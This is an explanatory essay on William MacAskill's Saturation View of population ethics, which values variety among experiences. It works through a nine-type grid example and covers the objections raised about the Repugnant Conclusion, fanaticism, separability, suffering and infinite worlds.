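The Saturation View needs no separate exchange rate between variety and welfare, because variety affects how it adds up welfare. MacAskill set out the theory in a draft for Forethought dated 24 April 2026. In a follow-up from May, he describes a joint paper with Tarsney as still in progress. He adds that an earlier version discounted lives for their similarity to other lives, and that this caused problems he considered serious.

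MacAskill compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each experience someone has sends current to the lamp above its hue and to the lamps nearby. As its current grows, a lamp brightens more and more slowly, approaching a maximum it never reaches. If all the experiences are good, the value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, most of which stays dark if the world contains only a trillion copies of one pleasure.

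### How the theory calculates value

On this theory, each value-bearer belongs to a type, which is its qualitative character. The type of an experience might include its emotion, such as joy or awe, which senses it involves, what it is about and how it develops over time. It does not include the experience's welfare level.

A distance between types records how alike they are. Each value-bearer adds intensity at its own type and, more weakly, at similar types. At any type s, the positive intensity is

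I⁺(s) = the sum, over every value-bearer i with positive welfare, of f(uᵢ) × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ)).

- tᵢ is the type of value-bearer i, and uᵢ is its welfare.
- f converts welfare into intensity. In the simplest version, f(u) = u.
- d(tᵢ, s) is the distance between the types tᵢ and s.
- R(uᵢ) is the value-bearer's reach, the distance at which its influence ends. Reach may be greater for higher welfare.
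- κ (kappa) describes how influence fades. It is 1 at distance zero, never increases with distance, and is 0 from the end of the reach onwards.

Suppose an experience has welfare 10 and reach 2, and its influence decreases linearly with distance. The experience adds 10 to the intensity at its own type, 5 at a type one unit away, and nothing at a type two units away.

The theory calculates negative intensity, I⁻(s), in the same way from value-bearers with negative welfare. A saturation function, φ (phi), then converts each intensity into an illumination between 0 and 1. It always rises with intensity, but by less and less, and never reaches 1. The value of the world is

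V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

The integrals add up over all types, so the formula subtracts total negative illumination from total positive illumination. The measure μ (mu) gives the size of each region of types, as area does on the colour wheel. C(s) is the most value that each unit of size around s can contribute, and these caps must add up to a finite total.

Forethought also requires that a fixed amount of the possible value can't be achieved with any single type, however many copies there are. A world of copies is therefore always less valuable than the best varied worlds.

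### A landscape of nine types

The draft illustrates the theory with nine types in a three-by-three grid. Value-bearers of the central type always have welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, while those of the eight outer types have welfare at least 0.01 above or below zero. A value-bearer of an outer type divides its welfare equally between its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore contributes to four cells and an edge type to six. The central type contributes only to its own cell. A cell with intensity x has illumination x/(x + 1), and all cells have the same cap.

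Forethought works through a population of four. Two are of the red type, with welfare 3 and 5; one is purple, with welfare 6; and one is turquoise, with welfare −4. Red and turquoise are corner cells, and purple is the edge cell next to red.

| Type | Total welfare | Cells reached | Intensity in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 4 | 2 positive |
| Purple | 6 | 6 | 1 positive |
| Turquoise | −4 | 4 | 1 negative |

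Purple reaches all four of red's cells, so each of them has a positive intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75. Purple's other two cells each have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5. Positive illumination is therefore 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Negative illumination is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world has value 2. On the total view, its value would be 10.

The same grid can show how much variety is worth in welfare. The comparison below is an illustration and not part of the draft. The varied world has equal welfare in each of the eight outer types, and the uniform world has all its welfare in one edge type.

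| Total welfare | Value of varied world | Value of uniform world | Welfare the uniform world needs to match the varied one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.558 | 0.545 | 0.615, or 2.5% more |
| 6 | 3.49 | 3.00 | 8.33, or 39% more |
| 60 | 7.71 | 5.45 | No amount is enough |

With 60 units of welfare, the uniform world has an intensity of 10 in each of six cells, so its value is 6 × 10/11, or about 5.45. The varied world has an intensity of 4.375 in each corner cell, 7.5 in each edge cell and 12.5 in the centre, so its value is about 7.71. The uniform world's value stays below 6 however much welfare it contains, because three cells remain dark. The varied world's value passes 6 at about 20 units of welfare.

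On the Saturation View, the value of copies has an upper limit, so variety becomes more important as resources grow. A bonus for variety with a fixed upper limit would matter less and less if copies could keep adding value without limit.

The grid also shows that the theory does not require every type to exist. If the varied world divided its 60 units among only the four edge types, its value would rise slightly, to about 7.77, because edge types also light the corners. On the Saturation View, a type matters only as part of a region that something nearby can light, whereas a believer in plenitude would regret the missing corner types.

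### How many copies it takes

In the grid, a single experience can bring its region close to saturation. MacAskill prefers a much gentler version, soft saturation. In his follow-up to the Forethought draft, he writes that an exact copy or near-copy of the best life would add almost as much value as the original. Background specks are enough to make near-copies count in full on Unification, but they make no real difference here, because trivially different minds all fall in the same small region.

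The draft describes two ways to make saturation soft. One is to suppose that half the maximum illumination requires an enormous number of copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. The other is to choose a function that stays almost straight for longer, such as

φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k).

With k = 10, the function differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000, even when illumination is halfway to its maximum.

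Suppose that it takes 10³⁶ moments of warmth to reach half the maximum, and that φ(x) is x/(x + 1). The trillionth moment is then worth only about two parts in a trillion trillion less than the first. A civilisation with the trillion units of resources in the earlier example should therefore still choose Uniform Bliss from the four futures, because it contains the most welfare. This version of the theory doesn't support the view that a trillion identical minds would be bleak.

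At a much larger scale, the ranking reverses. Häggström's illustrative figure of 10⁴⁵ very happy beings in the Milky Way would mean about 10⁵⁶ in a hundred billion such galaxies. If they were all copies, their combined value could not exceed that of 10³⁶ unsaturated ones. If the civilisation instead spread them over 10²⁴ types, far enough apart not to overlap, each type would have 10³² members and remain far from saturated. The varied future would then be worth about 10²⁰ times as much, and would still be far better if its members were only half as happy. Variety could therefore matter hardly at all or more than almost anything else, depending on how quickly a region saturates, and nobody has suggested how to measure that.

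The answer also depends on how finely the theory divides types. A reader of the Forethought newsletter imagines copying one life that includes friendship, romance, scholarship, sport and art. If the types are broad, Copied Lives may cover most of the important ones. If they are very narrow, every life with a slightly different balance of these things adds something new, and the reader worries that the theory would then treat permutations as valuable for their own sake. MacAskill expects the best world to need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If each type can cover only a trillion-trillionth of the landscape, a life with a billion different kinds of experience would cover at most a thousand-trillionth of it, however many times that life was copied.

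Another reader of the newsletter objects that one person's first M&M could be worth more than perfect bliss for any number of people, if enough others had already had that kind of bliss. This happens in the nine-cell grid. If a corner type already has 4,000 units of welfare, doubling that amount adds about 0.002 to the world's value. A single pleasure with welfare 0.01 adds about 0.0075 if it belongs to the opposite corner and there was no welfare in that region before. With soft saturation, such cases still arise, but only once there are astronomical numbers of near-copies.

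### Keeping variety fixed

The Saturation View keeps only restricted versions of Pareto and Anonymity, which apply when the types stay the same. In the small version of Variety, raising the gardener and the composer to the explorer's level of welfare is still an improvement, as long as they remain a gardener and a composer. Replacing them with two more explorers at that level changes the types, so the restricted version of Anonymity does not imply that the resulting world is equally good.

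MacAskill uses the same method against an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox. Parfit asks us to imagine a time before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In one possible history, everyone lives on one side and is very well off. In another, the Americas also contain people, who are worse off but have lives well worth living. It is hard to believe that their existence makes the world worse, since it harms no one. Now suppose conditions change so that the worse-off people gain more than the better-off lose. That seems to be an improvement, because total welfare rises and inequality falls. Yet it produces a larger population with a lower quality of life than the original, and repeating the steps can lower it further.

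Forethought states the argument using two principles. Under Dominance Addition, a world becomes no worse if everyone in it gains and extra people with positive welfare are added. Under Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, if two worlds have the same population, the one with more equal welfare and a higher average is better. Suppose world A has 1,000 people at level 100. We raise them to 101 and add 999,000 people at level 1, which makes the average 1.1. We then move all one million people to level 2. The two principles together imply that this final world is better than A, and with a larger population the final level could be as low as we like.

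MacAskill restricts both principles to cases where the types of life stay the same. To reach the final world without losing variety, the people who began at level 101 would have to keep the same types of life at level 2. MacAskill denies that this is always possible. Under an assumption he calls low-welfare confinement, barely positive value-bearers can cover only part of the landscape, so the best possible world made entirely of them is less valuable than the best possible world made of better ones.

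In the grid, barely positive value-bearers can exist only in the central cell. A world with 10⁴⁹ members of each outer type, all at level 10, has a value close to 9. A world with 10¹⁰⁰ members of the central type, all at level 0.001, still has a value below 1.

MacAskill claims that the grid version satisfies his restricted form of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, but there is a counterexample. Suppose a thousand people of one corner type are at level 5, and one person of the opposite corner type is at level 10. Now suppose the thousand rise to 5.1 and the one falls to 6. Everyone keeps the same type, total welfare rises from 5,010 to 5,106, and the distribution becomes more equal. But the value of the world falls from about 6.14 to 5.80, because extra welfare adds less value where there are already many similar lives, as with the thousand, than where there are few, as with the one.

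The counterexample also affects a reply in MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft. A commenter, Vitalik, had suggested that, in a world of a billion equally comfortable people, the theory would favour giving extra resources to one person to create the missing type of "wealthy tycoon". MacAskill answers that welfare is not part of a type, so making someone richer does not by itself add variety, and that inequality is never good if variety stays fixed. The counterexample shows that inequality can be good even when everyone's type stays fixed. MacAskill could restrict the egalitarian principle further, to people of the same type. The theory would still block the Repugnant Conclusion, because blocking it depends on confinement, but it would keep less of the original principle's appeal.

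The grid also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion more strongly than most people would want. A single member of an edge type with welfare above 1.2 has a value above 1, and so is better than any number of barely positive lives. Soft saturation avoids this but blocks the conclusion too weakly. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 10¹², and about the same value if saturation is soft and their lives are varied. If barely positive lives can together reach a value of, for example, 10³⁰, some enormous population of them is better than the ten billion.

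A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post makes a similar point, comparing 10²⁰ distinct lives barely worth living with 10⁷ extremely good ones. MacAskill can still deny the general conclusion, because he needs only one excellent world that is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living. But that world may have to be vastly larger and more varied than Parfit's population of ten billion, which many who reject the Repugnant Conclusion have in mind. Lowering the caps on the value of barely positive types of life would help, but it would also reduce the value of the first life of each such type. The theory would then no longer agree closely with the total view about small populations.

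### Is confinement just a patch?

Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's EA Forum post, calls low-welfare confinement an "ad hoc mathematical patch". He thinks barely positive lives could just as easily take more forms than excellent ones. If every type could occur at a barely positive level, a large enough population of such lives could cover the whole landscape and come as close to the maximum as any excellent world. The Repugnant Conclusion would then return.

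MacAskill answers that types and distances are tools for expressing judgements about value and need not describe anything independent of those judgements. Only "variety worth having" should count, and our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that a world of drab lives has little of it. MacAskill also says that such a world seems a terrible loss even apart from the Repugnant Conclusion, because it contains nothing truly wonderful.

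Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises this approach for fitting the mathematics to the intuitions of MacAskill and his collaborators. It compares the approach to what the philosopher Karl Popper called historicism, the belief that a powerful enough method can reveal the course of human affairs. The comparison seems strained, since a ranking of possible worlds does not predict which of them will happen. Moral philosophers also routinely adjust theories to fit considered judgements, but this becomes a problem when MacAskill counts the theory's escape from the Repugnant Conclusion as an argument for valuing variety. If he assumes confinement because the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable, the escape shows that his theory is consistent but gives little further reason to believe it.

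MacAskill's other answer relies on an independent notion of similarity. He argues that barely positive welfare covers a tiny range of levels, so it probably covers a tiny share of the variety. This does not follow if types are defined without reference to welfare. Suppose there are a thousand types, and each can occur at any level from 0 to 100. The range from 0 to 0.01 is one ten-thousandth of the levels, but all thousand types can occur within it.

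MacAskill argues more convincingly that some types of experience have no faint form. A bicycle ride can be only just pleasant, but he thinks creative insight, orgasm and the appreciation of the sublime cannot. He also sees no reason to expect many types that exist only at barely positive levels. These claims are plausible if we judge each experience separately, so that an insight during a headache counts as one good experience and one bad one. But solving an easy crossword clue may be a mild version of making a great discovery. If we call them different types because one is much more thrilling, we are defining types partly by something very like welfare.

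In the appendix to the draft, Forethought offers two conditions, either of which would be enough for confinement. The first is that barely positive types occupy a small region with low caps. The second is that barely positive value-bearers have a small reach and cannot spread densely over the landscape. Another commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post finds the first condition contrived and the second somewhat less so, but thinks some contrivance is acceptable if the purpose of population ethics is to organise our intuitions.

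Confinement helps only if illumination has a ceiling. A reader of the Forethought newsletter asks why the theory uses a ceiling instead of a logarithm, which also gives each copy less value than the last but never stops growing. A logarithm would be enough to make variety valuable. But if illumination in the grid were ln(1 + x), the world with 10⁴⁹ excellent members of each outer type would be worth about 1,035, and a world with 10⁴⁵³ barely positive members would be worth more. So the intuition that copies add less and less does not by itself justify a ceiling. MacAskill argues for a ceiling on the grounds that there is only so much valuable territory to light, which is easier to accept if a thousand variations on warmth exhaust what is good about warmth.

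### Lives full of highs and lows

Confinement is harder to defend for Parfit's other kind of barely worthwhile life, in which ecstasies only just outweigh agonies. A reader of the Forethought newsletter points out that these lives could be arbitrarily varied, so enough of them might still be better than a billion marvellous lives.

If value belongs to whole lives, MacAskill would have to deny that rollercoaster lives have the right kind of variety, even though they may include every joy found in excellent lives. If it belongs to experiences, confinement applies only to faint experiences, and the joys in a rollercoaster life are not faint. Forethought concludes that the theory then implies a rollercoaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

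In the grid, suppose each person has eight joys at level 10, one of each outer type, and one agony of a corner type at level −79.99, so that each life has a net welfare of 0.01. As the population grows, positive illumination approaches 9 and negative illumination approaches 4, so the value of the world approaches 5. That is better than the varied world with 6 units of welfare and no suffering, which has a value of 3.49, but worse than the one with 60 units. If the agonies were as varied as the joys, the two illuminations would almost cancel, leaving the world with hardly any value. So a rollercoaster world does well in the grid only if everybody suffers in much the same way, which seems a poor reason to prefer it.

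MacAskill does not find the rollercoaster version repugnant, and he is commissioning research into what most people think. The blog post *is it repugnant* raises the same question, noting that Parfit asked readers to concentrate on lives of constant low value. Some people may well find a life of great love and great grief more acceptable than a life of muzak, even if each is barely worth living. MacAskill also has a separate reason to assign value to experiences rather than whole lives. If whole lives bore the value, the theory could favour a small benefit to someone with a very unusual life over a larger benefit to a worse-off person with a common one. The counterexample with the two corner types suggests that a similar preference could arise between common and unusual experiences.

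### Tiny chances of enormous value

A ceiling on value also affects choices under risk. MacAskill defines fanaticism as the implication that, for any guaranteed good outcome and any chance of success, however tiny, some gamble with that chance is better, even though it yields nothing if it fails. The total view has this implication if we rank gambles by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a guaranteed outcome worth 10¹² is worse than a one in 10²⁰ chance of any outcome worth more than 10³².

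On the Saturation View, no prize can be worth more than a fixed maximum, Vmax. A gamble that succeeds with probability p therefore has an expected value of at most p × Vmax, and a guaranteed outcome B is better whenever

p < V(B) / Vmax.

In the grid, where the maximum is 9, a guarantee of the varied world with 60 units of welfare is better than any gamble with less than about an 86% chance of success. This result doesn't require ignoring small probabilities, so the theory can keep the ordinary rules for calculating expected value.

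Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades, is left with a chance of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

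Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes allows refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Theories with a ceiling on value, such as the Saturation View, are timid.

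In the grid, someone who starts with a varied world of 1 unit of welfare should accept the devil's first four trades, which leave a 99.6% chance of 10,000 units. The fifth trade would raise the prize to 100,000 units, but the world's value is already so close to its ceiling that the gain wouldn't justify the extra 0.1% risk. Once the world has 20,000 units, no increase would justify that risk. MacAskill discusses the same trades and thinks the refusal is principled, because by then more welfare could come only from near-copies of what already exists in abundance. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has such a limit, and especially that further years of suffering could become less and less bad.

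Soft saturation makes the theory less timid but brings it closer to fanaticism. If a landscape has 10²⁴ separate regions and each can hold as much value as 10³⁶ happy beings at level 1, the ceiling is 10⁶⁰. Ten billion people at level 100 are worth about 10¹². On this theory, it would be better to give up their guaranteed existence for a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of a future worth half the maximum, since the gamble's expected value is 5 × 10¹⁹. The gamble would be worse only if the chance were below about one in 5 × 10⁴⁷.

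## What it costs to let one life's value depend on others

On the Saturation View, a new experience adds less value if many similar experiences exist elsewhere. So the value that a child's delight at the sea adds to the world can depend on children the child will never meet. The total view does not imply this because it satisfies separability, the principle that people who are the same in both options do not affect which option is better. Under separability, if creating a gardener is better than creating a composer when the rest of the universe is empty, it is also better when the rest of the universe contains a trillion gardeners.

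MacAskill thinks that anyone who values variety has to give this principle up, and a short proof supports him. Suppose a gardener and a composer would have equally good lives. A believer in variety thinks that one of each is better than two gardeners, and also better than two composers. The mixed pair and the two gardeners have one gardener in common. Separability lets us ignore that gardener, so creating a composer must be better than creating a gardener. But the same reasoning applied to the mixed pair and the two composers implies that creating a gardener must be better than creating a composer. This contradiction arises for every theory on which variety between lives makes a world better, whether or not the theory involves saturation or ceilings, and whatever formula it uses.

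Separability also leaves few theories to choose from. In a draft for Forethought, MacAskill reports a theorem by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson. Given some standard technical axioms, the only separable population axiologies are critical-level views, including the total view, whose critical level is zero. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, list the axioms as Pareto, Anonymity, completeness (the theory can compare any two worlds) and continuity (slight changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking). They describe the remaining family more broadly, to include prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Every theory in the family converts each person's welfare into a number by a fixed rule and adds up the results.

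### Egyptians and aliens

The usual argument for separability is the Egyptology objection to the average view. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981, and Parfit later made the ancient Egyptians its standard example. On the average view, a child at welfare level 6 improves the world if everyone else who ever lives averages 5, and makes it worse if they average 7. A couple deciding whether to have a child would therefore have a reason to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

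Tarsney and colleagues use the objection against Kalle Grill's proposal to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. Under this proposal, ancient Egyptians no longer affect the value of a child born today, but they still affect the value of a child born in ancient Mesoamerica, whose parents could not have known that Egypt existed. If cicadas have welfare, parents might also have a reason to avoid conceiving in a year when a large brood hatches.

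The same paper allows that some failures of separability are much easier to accept. An egalitarian might care about inequality only between people who trade with each other or share a government. How well a baby's neighbours live seems relevant to whether the baby's birth makes things better. On the Saturation View, the relevant relationship is similarity, and it is doubtful whether similarity matters in the same way, since two people may love the same kind of music but live on planets that never make contact.

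MacAskill offers a speculative reason to think that similarity does matter. Parfit held that what matters in survival is a psychological connection between earlier and later selves, produced by a causal chain. MacAskill imagines a teletransporter that breaks down while, by chance, a perfect copy of the traveller appears at the other end. He thinks the traveller has survived. If survival needs no causal chain, then very similar lives anywhere in the universe might count as parts of one life. Few people insist on separability within a life, so this would explain why copies add less than new kinds of life. But a series of people, each closely resembling the next, can lead from a gardener to a composer, so similarity doesn't sort people into separate lives.

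### How far the damage spreads

MacAskill's main reply is that the Saturation View departs from separability only in unusual circumstances. One reason is tiny reach, the assumption that each experience affects a minute part of the landscape of types. If two populations affect no region in common, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The nine-cell grid can't illustrate this, because every type in it affects the central cell. Suppose instead that each experience in a larger landscape affects at most a trillion-trillionth of it. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. Even if each had a billion experiences, all of different types, those experiences would together affect at most one ten-thousandth of the landscape. Aliens with very different minds would therefore be unlikely to affect the value of human lives.

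Tiny reach helps less with the Egyptians, because they enjoyed music, beer and their children much as people do now. For this case MacAskill needs soft saturation, the assumption that near-copies lose almost no value until their number is astronomical. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* estimates that about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth. Suppose each had a billion pleasant moments, all of the same type, and it takes 10³⁶ such moments to reach half the maximum illumination. A new moment of that type would then lose only about a millionth of its value, so parents would have no practical reason to study Egypt.

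MacAskill also thinks that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, Egypt's history would seem relevant, and creating something new would seem more valuable. This example will persuade people who already dislike copies, but others will think that one more happy Egypt is as good as the first.

Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's EA Forum post, argues that the trouble still counts even if it arises only with enormous numbers. The Repugnant Conclusion also needs an enormous population, and MacAskill counts it against the total view. His point seems right. Large background populations could also be real. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* mentions that a spacefaring civilisation could contain 10³⁰ individuals or more. If each of them had a billion moments of warmth, a new moment of warmth here would have only about a millionth of its usual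 value, and we might have no way of discovering that they exist.

This ignorance would change what a civilisation should build. Suppose a moment of warmth is worth 1 if warmth is rare in the universe and almost nothing if it is common, while a more unusual pleasure is worth 0.6 either way. If there is a 50% chance that distant aliens have already filled galaxies with warmth, the expected value of a moment of warmth is about 0.5, so the civilisation should build the more unusual pleasure. In general, it should guess what aliens are likely to build and build something else. A believer in the total view can choose warmth without thinking about aliens.

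Giving up separability also makes people open to manipulation. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* describes a case in which everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. With so many background lives near level zero, the average view would rank our options almost as the total view does. If we believed in saturation instead, the Andromedans could get us to stop producing warmth by filling their own galaxy with it. We could not influence them in the same way, because what they think best for their galaxy doesn't depend on what exists in ours.

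Counting only what lies in one's causal future, the part of the universe that one's actions can still affect, would avoid these problems, but it is hard to explain why an act that improves this part should count as an improvement if it makes the whole world worse. The restriction would also defeat the purpose of valuing variety, because each generation would ignore everything its ancestors had enjoyed and start again with the most efficient pleasure.

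### A complaint from the person who loses

Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off, and asks in a comment on the Forethought newsletter what we could say to that person. We could say that the universe is now more varied, but nobody in it benefits from the variety. Thornley quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question to ask about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?", not how interesting it is to look at.

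The complaint is strongest when the same person would exist in both worlds. Imagine that a designer can give Ana either an explorer's life at level 10 or a gardener's life at level 8. If she would be the same person in both, she can object to being made a gardener. If the explorer would have been somebody else, Ana has no such complaint, because she would not have existed had the designer made the explorer instead. This will often be true when a civilisation designs new minds from spare matter. If everyone's type stays the same, the Saturation View never favours making a gardener worse off unless somebody else gains. But it can favour giving Ana the gardener's life even when she could have been the explorer, so it does not avoid the complaint entirely.

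MacAskill gives two replies in his follow-up to the Forethought draft. One is that Pareto rules out much more than the value of variety. If an unvisited forest has value of its own, a world that keeps the forest could be better even though everyone in it is slightly worse off. Many people believe something similar about art or knowledge, so they cannot use Pareto to object to valuing variety.

Someone who thinks that only welfare matters can reject the forest's value too. That person is an important opponent for MacAskill, who wants to stay close to the idea that a world's value depends only on facts about beings with welfare. People who value patterns in the distribution of welfare don't always reject Pareto. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that egalitarians generally want their theories to satisfy it, so that equality never justifies harming some people when nobody gains.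 Someone who values variety could accept the same limit, but would then have to rank Homogeneity above Variety whenever the same people would exist in both.

MacAskill also replies that there is no good reason to object when a moment in a varied life is less than the best. This applies to Ana only if the boundaries between people do not matter, since the richer whole is not her life. MacAskill's idea about survival without a causal chain does not help. It would unite lives that closely resemble each other, but the variety that is supposed to justify Ana's loss is between very different lives.

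### Suffering of many kinds and of one kind

If variety makes good worlds better, it may also make bad worlds worse. MacAskill imagines two hells with the same number of victims. In Diverse Hell, each victim suffers a different torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is an exact copy of the worst-off victim in Diverse Hell. MacAskill is inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse, but he is much less sure of this than he is of his view about good worlds.

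Traditional pictures of hell are mixed evidence. Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist hells contain many kinds of torment, though this is partly because each punishment is meant to fit a sin. Sisyphus's punishment is horrifying largely because he has to roll the same boulder up the same hill for ever.

Treating good and bad experiences symmetrically has a disturbing result. In the nine-cell grid, suppose Diverse Hell contains 60 units of suffering, spread evenly over the eight outer types. Uniform Hell contains 66 units, all of one edge type, because everyone in it suffers as much as the worst-off victim in Diverse Hell. Diverse Hell has a value of about −7.7 and Uniform Hell has a value of −5.5, so Uniform Hell ranks higher, although nobody in it suffers less and most victims suffer more. Thornley's complaint is much harder to answer when it is made on behalf of someone whose torture became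 worse for the sake of uniformity.

In a follow-up, MacAskill suggests that all bad experiences could instead count as a single type. Differences between tortures would then not matter, and Uniform Hell would be worse because it contains more suffering. But if suffering still saturates, this version makes another problem worse, because any kind of suffering, anywhere, would make each further instance of every other kind less bad.

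MacAskill calls that other problem "cheap suffering". Suppose one corner type in the grid already has 4,000 units of suffering. Its four cells are then so close to the limit that no further amount of that suffering could lower the world's value by more than about 0.004. A single corner-type pleasure with welfare 0.01 would raise the value by about 0.01. So creating that faint pleasure along with a trillion more victims of the same suffering would be better than doing nothing. Häberli points out that torture is no less bad for a victim when others have suffered something similar.

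If saturation happened quickly, the billionth hen in a row of identical cages would matter far less than the first. Soft saturation avoids that result at any scale that exists on Earth, but the case with a trillion victims would still arise at some larger scale. MacAskill regards his theory's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it, and considers three ways to handle the problem.

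| Treatment of suffering | How bad a world can be | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering adds up and only good experiences saturate | Bad without limit | Tiny risks of enough suffering outweigh everything else |
| Both saturate, with equal limits | As bad as the best world is good | Cheap suffering |
| Both saturate, with a larger limit for suffering | Much worse than the best world is good | Cheap suffering, and some suffering that no amount of good can outweigh |

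If suffering adds up without limit, very mild suffering can outweigh all possible happiness. No amount of happiness in the grid is worth more than 9, so a thousand people at level −0.01 would outweigh it, because their total is −10. Fanaticism also returns, because a tiny chance of enough mild suffering can determine which option is better. MacAskill's example uses Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in ordinary notation. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus a one in Graham's number chance of enough lives just below neutral.

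Setting a larger limit for suffering than for happiness avoids fanaticism and fits the common feeling that the worst things are worse than the best things are good. Suppose the worst possible world is ten times as bad as the best is good. Once a world's suffering passes a tenth of its limit, no amount of happiness can make that world good overall. MacAskill is unsure whether this is a fault.

He argues that every theory with a limit on badness faces something like cheap suffering. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains vast suffering. You can press a button that will create one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives will lower the world's value by less than the happy life would raise it,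 so anyone who maximises expected value should press the button. The only ways to avoid this are to remove the limit, which brings back fanaticism, or to stop maximising expected value. The argument shows that the problem isn't peculiar to theories of variety, but not that cheap suffering is the most acceptable of the three options. Many people would rather accept fanaticism than say that a trillion lives of suffering hardly matter.

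### Unusual people and ordinary people

A theory that gives extra value to rarity can also be unfair to people alive now. If whole lives are the value-bearers, the Saturation View can favour "weirdos" over worse-off "normies", in MacAskill's words. Suppose a thousand people in one corner of the grid are at welfare level 1, while one person in the opposite corner is at level 10. Giving that person half a unit of welfare raises the world's value by about 0.03. Giving a whole unit to one of the thousand raises it by about 0.000016. The smaller benefit to the better-off person therefore adds nearly 2,000 times as much value.

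MacAskill prefers to assign value to experiences rather than whole lives. This helps a good deal, since a hermit with a very unusual life still has ordinary headaches, and relieving them would be worth no more than relieving anyone else's. But if a drug would give the hermit a rare kind of joy, the theory could still favour the hermit over someone who would get more of a common kind.

MacAskill accepts that an unequal world can be better than an equal one if it is more varied. He compares this to the view that an unequal society with great art could be better than an equal society with none. He also claims that a prioritarian version of his theory would always favour equality when variety stays fixed. The earlier counterexample, in which a thousand similar people gained a little and one unusual person lost more, also contradicts this claim. If we give priority to the worse off by taking the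 square root of each person's welfare before adding up intensity, the world's value still falls, from about 5.32 to 5.13.

A reader of the Forethought newsletter who has an identical twin asked whether he has less moral worth than other people. On the soft version of the Saturation View, having one near-copy makes no noticeable difference. More importantly, the view ranks outcomes and does not assign rights, so someone who accepts it can still hold that a doctor must treat twins the same as other patients.

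### If everything already exists

The total view has well-known difficulties if the universe contains infinitely many people. A finite gain doesn't change an infinite total, and a world with infinite happiness and infinite suffering has no total at all. The Saturation View gives even a world like that a finite value. It also ranks infinitely many copies of one happy life plus a few different happy lives above the copies alone.

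However, as Bostrom argued when discussing copied brains, an infinite universe with random variation would almost certainly contain every possible experience infinitely many times. The whole landscape would then be at its limit. If the limits for good and bad were equal, total illumination in the grid would be 9 − 9 = 0, and nothing anyone did could change it. Another reader of the Forethought newsletter concludes that even murder would not make such a world worse.

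A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft thinks infinite worlds are a worse problem for the Saturation View than for the total view. A believer in the total view can compare two infinite worlds by adding up the difference for each person. If the only difference is that one child is happier, the sum is positive. That method doesn't help the Saturation View, because an extra experience adds no value once its region has reached the limit.

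MacAskill considers accepting this result, on the grounds that a fully lit landscape is as good as a world can be, but leans towards allowing infinitesimal gains. He would measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large numbers as well as infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. If a region's intensity is the infinite number H, and its illumination is H/(H + 1), then adding 1 to its intensity raises its illumination by

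1 / ((H + 1)(H + 2)).

This is infinitesimal but still greater than zero, so creating a happy child is an improvement again.

Hyperreals have their own problem. Which of two infinite quantities is larger can depend on the choice of ultrafilter, a mathematical device for settling such comparisons, and nothing seems to make one choice correct. MacAskill replies that this affects only ties between worlds with the same ordinary value. But if the whole landscape has reached its limit, every choice we face is such a tie. Relieving five headaches would still be better than relieving one, because they belong to the same type, but whether to cure a headache or create a moment of awe could depend on which of the two regions has the greater infinity.

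Uncertainty makes this less paralysing in practice. If there is a 1% chance that the landscape is not yet full, any ordinary gain in that case outweighs any infinitesimal gain if it is full. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore still save a drowning child, but for an odd reason, since it would come almost entirely from the 1% chance.

### Discovering what is worth valuing

Cosmos Institute objects to the very idea of a landscape of possible experiences. It agrees that a varied future is better than a copied one, but holds that variety matters because people need it to find out what is worth caring about. It cites the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote that uniform circumstances hold back even the freest person, and Mill, who thought nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them. Mill therefore wanted society to permit "experiments in living". According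 to the Institute, craftsmen, traders and families each hold part of the knowledge gained this way, and some of it exists only in practice, so no theorist could collect it all into a map.

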